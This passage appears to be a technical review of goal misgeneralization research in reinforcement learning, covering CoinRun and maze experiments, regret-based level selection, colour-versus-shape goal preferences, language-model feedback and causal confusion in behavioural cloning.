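Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin at varying positions in the rightmost 20% of the level, and they went on to collect coins anywhere. The generator placed coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so the coin was short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. This share is much larger than 2%, but all the examples came from one small part of the level.

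### Proxies that were never perfect

In the tasks so far, the proxy worked perfectly until the experimenters moved the reward, but in Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests task it was only a good approximation, even in training. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each one used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

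Keys may be easier to learn about than chests because the agent encounters keys more often than it receives a reward. Picking up a key never earned a reward, so the training reward did distinguish the two goals, but an agent that overvalued keys lost little reward as a result.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game with monsters, shields and apples. Agents gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for each collision with a monster, and a shield destroyed a monster on contact. The best strategy was to collect shields while monsters remained and apples afterwards. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step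 episodes.

All these agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, until their performance stopped changing. The 25-step agents had plenty of data, but very little of it came from situations where collecting shields was a mistake. The designers supplied more of this data by lengthening the episodes, without altering the monsters, apples or rewards.

### Shares from 0.001% to 10%

Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for the threshold that the CoinRun experiment had left open. They built three grid worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' tasks, each a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls:

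- In "cheese in the corner", the mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and anywhere in separating levels.
- In "cheese on a dish", the cheese lies on a dish in ordinary levels, and the two are placed independently in separating levels. Reaching either one ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a point.
- In "keys and chests", ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

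The researchers trained agents with separating levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the total, and trained others with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested every agent only on separating levels.

With domain randomization, which draws new levels from the same mixture throughout training, agents pursued the proxy until separating levels made up about 10% of the mixture in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't a general rule.

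Low scores alone would not show that the agents had learned the wrong goal, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made further checks. In the two cheese tasks, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, but on separating levels they reached the corner or the dish more often as they reached the cheese less often. In keys and chests, the agents carried more keys than they could use.

### Finding the levels where the agent does badly

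Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested two methods that search for levels with high regret, meaning levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible return. Prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and alternates between two steps:

1. Generate 256 new levels, let the agent play them without learning from them, and estimate its regret in each. Keep the levels with the highest estimates, discarding lower ones from the buffer.
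2. Draw levels from the buffer, favouring those with high estimated regret. Train the agent on them and update the estimates.

The method performs the first step about twice as often as the second. ACCEL ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") performs them equally often and adds a third step. After each round of training, it copies the levels just played, makes 12 small random edits to each copy, and keeps the copies with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move an object, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one. In the two cheese tasks, edits didn't move the cheese or the dish.

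If a mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is almost zero on levels where the cheese is there, so those levels soon drop out of the buffer. Levels where the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse misses it have regret close to 1. They stay in the buffer, and the mouse trains on them repeatedly until it learns to reach the cheese.

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. The other uses the exact best return, computed by a program that solves each level. For keys and chests, this program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting things. A designer with a real task would rarely have such a solver, so the results with exact regret show what the method could achieve with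 better estimates.

In the cheese-in-the-corner task, replay and ACCEL both worked at a 1% share of separating levels, with either exact or estimated regret, and some combinations worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did best, avoiding the proxy in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. Replay with estimated regret was the least reliable combination overall, although ACCEL with estimated regret failed badly in the keys-and-chests task.

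At 0.001%, the generator produces only about 16 separating levels in a training run on either cheese task. Since ACCEL's edits don't move the cheese, the mouse must have learned from roughly 16 cheese positions to look for cheese almost anywhere. ACCEL repeated these positions in mazes with different walls and starting points. Sixteen levels is far fewer than the 2,000 in CoinRun, but ACCEL trained the agent repeatedly on those levels and their edited copies.

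Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents from the corner task on 122 mazes that were identical except for the position of the cheese. Agents trained with more advanced methods or larger shares of separating levels generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents still had blind spots, squares where they failed to collect it.

### When estimated regret misleads

In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain domain randomization. The likely reason is that the agent rarely achieves a high return in a separating level by chance, even once, so the practical estimate, which is based on the returns it has achieved, underestimates what was possible. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, because ordinary levels have three keys and separating levels have three chests. But finding the only three chests in a separating level is much harder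 than finding any three of the ten in an ordinary level.

Suppose the agent has never opened more than one chest in a separating level, and now opens one every time. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0. In an ordinary level where it once opened three chests and now averages two, its estimated regret is 1, so the method gives the ordinary level higher priority. ACCEL makes the error worse by filling the buffer with copies of such ordinary levels. Replay, which can't copy levels, was less affected.

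Searching for levels with low return instead of high regret avoids the estimation problem, but it failed. About 80% of the levels in the buffer had cheese the mouse couldn't reach, compared with 18% of the ordinary levels the generator produced. Agents trained this way performed poorly even on ordinary levels.

### Whether this is a data remedy

In these experiments, regret-based training used a different objective from domain randomization, but the objective affected only which levels the agent trained on. The network, the reward and the rule for updating the network were the same, so the new objective changed the training data rather than adding an inductive bias. When every available level had the cheese in the corner, the regret-based methods had no useful levels to choose and failed as domain randomization did.

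This dependence is clearer in another version of ACCEL, whose edits could move the cheese to a random square or swap the numbers of keys and chests. It found separating levels even when the original mixture contained none, and the agents it trained avoided the proxy. But the designers had to include these edits. They had to know that the position of the cheese might matter, though not that the mouse would favour the corner.

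The regret-based methods also had the advantage of examining more data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave every method the same number of training steps, but the regret-based methods used extra steps to evaluate new or edited levels, and their runs took about twice as long on the cheese tasks. The methods therefore didn't have equal resources, though this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. In cheese on a dish at low shares, domain randomization with 1,500 million training steps still did worse than most regret-based methods with 200 million.

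### Share, number and length of training

The same percentage of separating levels can represent very different amounts of experience. Langosco and colleagues' agents returned to the same 100,000 levels throughout training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated 256 new levels for every 32,768 steps, or about 1.56 million levels in 200 million steps. Agents in the keys and chests environment had twice as much training. The table gives the approximate share of separating levels that worked with ordinary training and the amount of experience it represents, assuming that separating levels took up the same share of steps as of levels.

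| Task | Share that worked | Different separating levels | Steps spent in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 2% (smallest tried) | 2,000 | 4 million |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | 16,000 | 2 million |
| Cheese in the corner | 10% | 156,000 | 20 million |
| Keys and chests | 10% | 312,000 | 40 million |

The number of different separating levels doesn't determine success by itself. At a share of 1%, an agent in the corner task encountered about 16,000 of them and still pursued the proxy, whereas 2,000 made a large difference in CoinRun. The number of steps varies less between tasks, but still by a factor of 20.

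Longer training is a better test because it changes the amount of experience within one task. In the cheese on a dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued domain randomization well past 200 million steps. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy. The share stayed the same, so it can't be the only factor that determines whether agents pursue the proxy. The result also fits the theorem about ordinary training, in which a proxy becomes harder to sustain as training gets closer to the best possible average performance.

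At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps weren't enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues see this as a sign that regret-based methods are qualitatively better, as well as faster. A simpler explanation is that the low-share agents may have had too little experience in separating levels. At 0.01%, an agent spends about 150,000 of its 1,500 million steps in those levels. At 0.1%, it spends 200,000 of its first 200 million steps there, and that wasn't enough either. To settle this, researchers would have to keep the number of separating steps fixed while adding more ordinary levels.

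There is some reason to expect such dilution to hurt. Each training cycle has 256 levels, so at a share of 0.1%, more than three quarters of the cycles contain no separating level. The agent could forget what it learns from one separating level before it meets the next. Prioritized replay avoids this by repeating the same levels.

### Why the thresholds differ

One likely reason is how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the proxy. In cheese on a dish, a mouse that goes to an empty dish ends the episode and loses the whole reward. In keys and chests, a mouse that collects too many keys can still open its chests later. The agents discount future rewards by 0.1% per step, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of the next chest by only about 2%, unless the mouse runs out of time. Training therefore discourages the proxy much less in keys and chests.

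This doesn't explain the corner task, where a mouse that waits in the corner also loses the whole reward. The reason may be what the mouse learns from the ordinary levels. When the cheese is on a dish, the mouse practises reaching a marked square anywhere in the maze, and the separating levels only have to teach it which mark to follow. When the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse practises reaching only that square, so the separating levels have to teach it both to go to cheese elsewhere and how to get there. In CoinRun, a coin in the middle of the level is roughly on the way to the end, so the agent needs less new skill. This could also explain why a narrow range of coin positions was enough there.

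If this is right, some of the failures in the corner task are partly due to a lack of ability. The mouse could still reach the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but this doesn't show that it could reach the cheese. Shah and colleagues would still count a mouse as capable if a little more training brought out that skill.

The simplicity of the proxy could matter too. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that agents favour "move right" because it is a simple rule for choosing actions. The commenter on their post speculated that an agent might need fewer examples when the proxy is only slightly simpler than the intended goal, but noted that CoinRun does not fit this idea well. Its proxy is much simpler than the goal, yet separating levels had a large effect at a 2% share.

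Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested inductive bias by varying the number of grids that showed the dish. The mouse's view is a stack of grids, each showing the positions of one kind of object. In the main experiments, six identical grids showed the dish and one showed the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn about. When a single grid showed the dish, every method, including domain randomization, was somewhat robust even at small shares of separating levels. Adding dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce a mouse that pursued the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

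So the 1% threshold for cheese on a dish depends on an arbitrary choice about the input. The two remedies can also substitute for each other to some extent, since a less misleading input reduced the need for separating levels. But to make that change, a designer has to know that the dish is the proxy. The regret-based methods worked with the six grids without requiring that knowledge, as long as some separating levels were available.

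### More levels of the same kind

All of these tasks had many varied levels. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used more than a million, and Shah and colleagues drew on a pool of about 100 million. In all three cases, the agents still learned proxies when the reward stayed in its usual place, because new walls and enemies never made the proxy fail.

A small change to where the reward appears can therefore help more than a thousandfold increase in the number of levels. Even with plain domain randomization, the mouse needed cheese away from the corner in only one maze in ten.

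These experiments included the separating levels in training from the start. A designer who discovers a proxy later would have to add them to the training of an agent that already pursues it, and the thresholds might be higher. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that preferences from a first stage of training often persisted through a second stage with a different goal, though it didn't vary the share of separating levels.

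## Which goal agents learn when the data leave it open

When no training level separates two goals, what the agent does in a level where they conflict depends on its inductive bias and on chance. Experimenters can measure this bias by training an agent on an ambiguous task, offering it a choice that never came up in training, and recording what it picks.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The agent could not use position as a proxy, but the target was always both yellow and a line. They then replaced the yellow line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, since the training reward fits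 "find yellow things" equally well.

The 89% is weaker evidence of a preference for colour than it looks, because the agent often couldn't see the red line and so wasn't choosing between colour and shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent received the maze as a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which left each square in the largest mazes two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the picture to this size made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

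They therefore built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and clearly visible objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

### Agents that differ only in their random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the random seed between agents, which determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

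Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. Agents that were trained the same way and were equally skilled at mazes therefore pursued different goals.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to the way images encode colour. The network receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow combines red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids, and an agent can learn to find it using either one. On a black background, an agent that uses the red grid can't see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. If the agent uses the green grid, both objects look equally bright, and it may choose by the familiar shape instead. An apparent preference for colour or shape can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of grid.

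Colour explains only part of the behaviour. Across 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the yellow gem and a red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape too.

In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where it is visible in only one grid, and expected them to prefer a yellow line to a red gem. But about half pursued the gem, and the researchers could not explain why. In other tests, these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps treating them as walls. The yellow line's green component might have led some of them to avoid it too.

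Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, which shows up in all three grids, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue. The researchers searched the results of 11 tests for such outliers, so finding a few isn't surprising. But if one training run in 512 produces a particular oddity, 100 runs have only about an 18% chance of including it. A developer who can afford to train a large model only once has no other runs to compare it with.

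### Two proxies in one agent

Even within a single agent, different parts can learn different proxies. The agents in CoinRun, where the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level, had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's choices to reinforce.

Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to predict reward from the end wall.

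To see whether the actor had learned the same proxy, they made the wall permeable. An actor that pursued the wall would stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. The training levels also allowed the two to differ, because the episode ended at the coin and the actor never had to learn to stop there. The critic no longer influences the actor after training, so nothing corrects the mismatch. An engineer who inspected the critic to find the agent's goal would get the wrong answer, and an agent could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the intended goal perfectly.

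### Preferences across 276 pairs of objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young measured agents' preferences over many more objects and also varied the training history. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

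For testing, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

These agents had only ever trained with one object at a time, so training did not require their choices between objects to be consistent. To check whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

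P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose an agent chooses crosses over rings 73% of the time, and rings over diamonds 73% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a score difference of 1, so crosses and diamonds differ by 2, and the agent should choose crosses over diamonds 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over a larger set of about 300 agents, including some that trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze.

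*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn et al., 2023) reports a less consistent pattern in another simple environment, where agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals and the choice was often inexplicable. The two findings are compatible, because an agent whose scores for two objects are nearly equal will choose each about half the time.

In Brown and Young's experiment, the shape of the training object generally influenced later choices more than its colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. For example, an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects. But there were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

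### What remains of an earlier goal

One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young found the same persistence across the two-stage agents. A likely reason is that the second stage contained no examples that separated the old goal from the new one. The maze no longer had blue diamonds in it, so an agent lost no reward by keeping its preference for them.

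When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on the red cross alone, and a stronger preference for red. The agent could already find the red cross by its color, so it had little to gain from learning about crosses. This resembles gradient starvation in classifiers. Reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect otherwise.

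*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, suggests that agents learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because more settings of the network's parameters produce it. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. A fixed preference for simple goals doesn't readily explain the results above, where training on the same two goals in reverse order can lead to different preferences.

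Brown and Young also found that agents trained on more features pursued more of the test objects. When no training examples distinguished between the possible goals, training on more varied goals made the agents less selective.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w. An object's value to the agent is

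v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The table S describes how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. The method works as follows:

1. Set all ten numbers to the same starting value.
2. Simulate the first training stage by adjusting w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A term with weight τ discourages complete certainty.
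3. Carry the resulting w into the next stage and repeat with the new goal.
4. Use the final w to calculate the value of each test object, and from these the agent's likely choices.

If a stage runs to completion, the value of its goal reaches 1/τ, which is 1.43 for the fitted τ of 0.698. Each feature of the goal gains value in proportion to its strength. The fitted strengths were 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds. The values in the table below are calculated from these three strengths, with every value starting at zero and effects between features left out.

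| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

Training on the red diamond first gives red a value of 0.81. A red cross therefore starts the second stage at 0.81 and has only 0.63 left to gain. The cross shape gains 0.41 of that, compared with the 0.95 it would have gained without the first stage.

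The full model uses 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. It identified the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut pairs, or 79% when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, a version using only the last training stage scored 77%, so earlier training clearly matters. A version without the order of the stages scored 87%, so order matters much less on average than in the red-cross example. The model's error was almost as low for training histories it had not been fitted to.

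Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied a lot between seeds, so Brown and Young's averages over many training histories are more reliable than their examples of individual agents. A designer could use such a model to compare training sequences before running them, but would first have to list the features that might matter, because the predictions would not cover a proxy left off the list.

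### Why colour and shape results differ

Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to prefer colour, while Brown and Young's agents mostly preferred shape. One difference is how clearly the agents could see shapes. The objects in Langosco and colleagues' images were two or three pixels wide, enough to show colour but hardly any shape, whereas Brown and Young's were 16 by 16 pixels.

Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also preferred the yellow gem to the red line in mazes where the shapes were clear, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. The encoding of colour favoured the gem in those mazes, because the gem appears in both of the grids where the yellow training line did, while the red line appears in only one.

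In Brown and Young's mazes, the encoding may have favoured shape. The walls and some of the goals were black, so the floor must have been lighter. If it was white, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as dark crosses in the green grid, and an agent using that grid would naturally treat them alike.

Which goal an agent learns also depends on which colours and shapes the researchers compare. In Brown and Young's fitted model, crosses, rings and pluses had more influence than any colour, but red and blue had more influence than diamonds. Both studies used convolutional networks, so neither a general preference for colour nor one for shape would hold in both mazes. A designer who relies on inductive bias to choose the right goal would need to test that bias on the images the agent will see.

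### Goals given in language

Researchers have also tried to influence which goal an agent learns. Starace's master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), starts from the idea that rewards describe tasks too coarsely, since many tasks can produce the same reward. An instruction such as "go to the key" can carry more information, so the agent receives it as an extra input and learns to act on it.

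An instruction doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. If every training episode combines the words "get the coin" with a coin at the right-hand end, the agent can learn that these words mean "go right". The words help if the agent's language component already connects "coin" with coins in general, which is an inductive bias from earlier training. They also help if the training data include separating examples, such as episodes that use the same words in different situations or give different instructions in the same level. For example, an agent told sometimes to go to the coin and sometimes to the end wall can't succeed at both by always running right if the two are in different places.

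The designers can write an instruction without knowing the proxy, as long as they know what they want. But they have to specify the right detail. "Find the line" would be more informative to the maze agent than "find the yellow line", because the longer instruction doesn't settle whether a red line or a yellow gem is the better substitute.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model can also judge an agent's behaviour. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this with a mouse trained to find cheese in or near the upper right corner of a maze:

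1. They trained the mouse normally for two thirds of its 75 million steps.
2. They showed GPT-4 Turbo a sample of 300 of the mouse's runs and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location always went together.
3. They let the mouse run in new mazes with the cheese anywhere, without training on them, and collected 158 runs. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of runs and stated which it preferred.
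4. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences, and used it in place of the original reward for the rest of the mouse's training, in the original mazes.

They repeated this for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. When tested in mazes with randomly placed cheese, the mouse did better than an ordinarily trained one for seven of the ten sizes and about equally well for the other three. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training.

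The failure at size 1 makes sense because the new reward penalized the mouse for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, which never happened in the original mazes. At larger sizes, the original reward already distinguished the goals, and the language model's feedback probably strengthened that distinction.

The method also depends on examples that separate the goals, since GPT-4 gave its preferences on mazes with randomly placed cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory assume that designers may be unable to train in such mazes or to obtain the true reward there. If they can do both, training directly in those mazes would be simpler and avoid the language model's mistakes. In a separate check where half of the paths reached the cheese, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path did so only 77% of the time.

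GPT-4 could identify the proxy, which is encouraging, but it didn't fully replace the designers' knowledge. One of its answers listed eight possible weaknesses, including moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheese. The researchers were following up a known failure and acted only on the suggestion about the cheese's location. Someone who didn't know which suggestion was right would have had to build mazes for all eight. The comparison also seems to rest on one agent of each kind per region size, so the results may partly reflect differences between random seeds.

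### Asking a supervisor

Another approach tries to keep the agent from acting on its learned goal where that goal differs from the intended one, without changing the learned goal itself. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The designers don't need to know which proxy goal the agent learned, but they need a supervisor who knows the intended goal and is available after training.

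The agent also has to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. An agent that asked for help only when those estimates were unusual could run past a misplaced coin without asking.

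## Causal confusion in learning from demonstrations

An agent can also learn without a reward, by copying an expert. In behavioural cloning, the simplest way to do this, a computer records what the expert observes and does at each moment. A network then learns to predict the expert's action from the observation, just as a classifier learns to predict a label from an image. On its own, the agent takes whatever action the network predicts.

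de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate a failure of this method with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the driver's recorded actions closely, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, and the network treats it as the cause, a mistake known as causal confusion.

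The light predicts braking because braking lasts for a while. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for 20 frames each. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame, so the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors in 1,000 frames, or 98% accuracy. But a car following this rule on the road would never brake, because the light starts off and comes on only after the car brakes.

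Those 20 frames are separating examples, and they make up 2% of the frames, the same share as in the red-box robot's training. But unlike a classifier's mistakes, a driving agent's mistakes also affect what it observes next.

### More information, worse results

de Haan and colleagues tested this on five tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained one agent on the usual observations and another on observations that also included the previous action. In the games, this was a small number in the corner of the screen. Both agents had the same network design and the same demonstrations. In MountainCar and Hopper, the first agent received random noise in place of the previous action.

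With more demonstrations, the agents that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's score. The agents that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. Yet all of them predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly in held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the agent that received the previous action made better predictions but played worse. Held-out data from the same source are therefore a poor basis for choosing between agents, as they are for choosing between image classifiers.

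de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in results by Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained agents to drive in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

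Statistics on the demonstrations may not reveal which inputs the expert used. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two inputs the expert used carried 0.38 and 0.71. Under a standard causal test, an input counts as a cause only if it is still informative once the previous state and action are known. None of the three inputs would have passed, because MountainCar's previous state and action fully determine its next state. De Haan and colleagues therefore argue that the learner has to intervene, either by acting in the environment or by querying the expert.

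### Choosing among causal graphs

Their remedy searches for the right causal graph, which here is just a list of the inputs that influence the expert. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. The method works as follows:

1. Split the observation into separate factors. For the games, a network compresses each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, each of which should ideally describe one aspect of the scene.
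2. Train a single network to imitate the expert under every graph. For each training case, draw a graph at random, set the inputs it leaves out to zero, and tell the network which graph is in use.
3. Choose a graph by acting. Play an episode with one graph, record the total reward, and estimate how much each input adds to it. Favour graphs with the more useful inputs in the next episode, and repeat.
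4. Alternatively, choose by asking. Collect states in which the policies for different graphs disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and pick the graph that agrees best with the answers.

Thirty factors allow more than a billion graphs, but step 3 needs few episodes because it estimates only one number per factor. In MountainCar and Hopper, acting identified the correct graph and, after tens of episodes, brought the agents close to the score of agents that were not given the previous action. GAIL, which imitates through repeated trials in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes to perform as well in Hopper.

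Querying the expert closed only part of the gap, and it didn't work in the Atari games. Where it worked, it needed far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert about situations the learner encounters. DAgger took hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

This approach combines the two kinds of remedy. Ignoring some inputs is an inductive bias, and the new episodes or answers are data that determine which inputs to ignore. Little data is needed because it only has to select a policy, not train one. But the inputs must separate the factors cleanly. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the score fell from −137 to −145 with new episodes and from −140 to −165 with answers.

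### The copycat problem

Designers commonly show an agent several recent frames because a single frame doesn't reveal speed, but two frames are often enough for the agent to work out the previous action, even if it isn't displayed. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that repeats its previous action matches the driver at every moment except one, but it never drives off. Wen and colleagues call this failure the copycat problem.

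Researchers trained clones to imitate an expert on six simulated robots whose observations left out velocity. Each clone was trained on the last two observations. They then measured how well a separate network could predict a clone's next action from its previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks, and in Hopper the prediction error was about one eighth as large as for the expert. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some running robots never started to move.

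Discarding past observations isn't a general solution, though, because they contain both the shortcut and information the agent needs. In five of the six tasks, clones that received two observations did better than clones that received one.

### Confusion about causes, or drift into unfamiliar states

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute these failures to covariate shift rather than to causal confusion. Under covariate shift, the agent meets different inputs in use than in training, but the right action for each input stays the same. An early mistake takes the agent into states the expert rarely visited, where it makes more mistakes. Relying on the previous action makes this worse because each error feeds into the next decision.

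Spencer and colleagues mainly argue that nothing relevant is hidden from the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. With unlimited demonstrations covering every situation, a network that could represent the expert's policy would learn it, so the failures must come from too little data or an unsuitable network. Spencer and colleagues agree that a cause that influenced the expert but was hidden from the learner would be a problem even with unlimited data.

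They distinguish three situations:

- **Easy:** the network can represent the expert's policy, so collecting more demonstrations is enough.
- **Hard:** the network can't represent it, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits. Someone has to ask the expert about those states.
- **Goldilocks:** the network can't represent it, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Existing demonstrations are enough if training weights them properly.

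In the Goldilocks case, designers can run the learner in a simulator to find out which states it reaches, then give demonstrations from those states more weight. If frames with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off make up 1% of the demonstrations but 50% of the states the learner reaches, each of these frames gets a weight of 50. This resembles giving extra weight to rare groups of images, but nobody has to label the cases that need it because the learner's behaviour shows which ones they are.

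Spencer and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from compounding if the weights are accurate enough, but they couldn't demonstrate it on standard benchmarks because ordinary cloning already performed well there. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 3,258 in Hopper, compared with 3,554 for the expert, and came within the expert's margin of error in nearly all of the seven tasks. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues, among others, had found cloning weak, and report that it gave reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks. The size of the effect in these benchmarks therefore depends on how well researchers train the clones. Spencer and colleagues don't dispute that the problem occurs in real driving.

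The more useful view depends on whether the demonstrations contain examples that separate the true cause from a proxy. In the brake-light case, the frames where braking starts do this. Spencer and colleagues are right that enough such examples would resolve the confusion, but image classifiers often rely on a proxy even when the training data contain exceptions.

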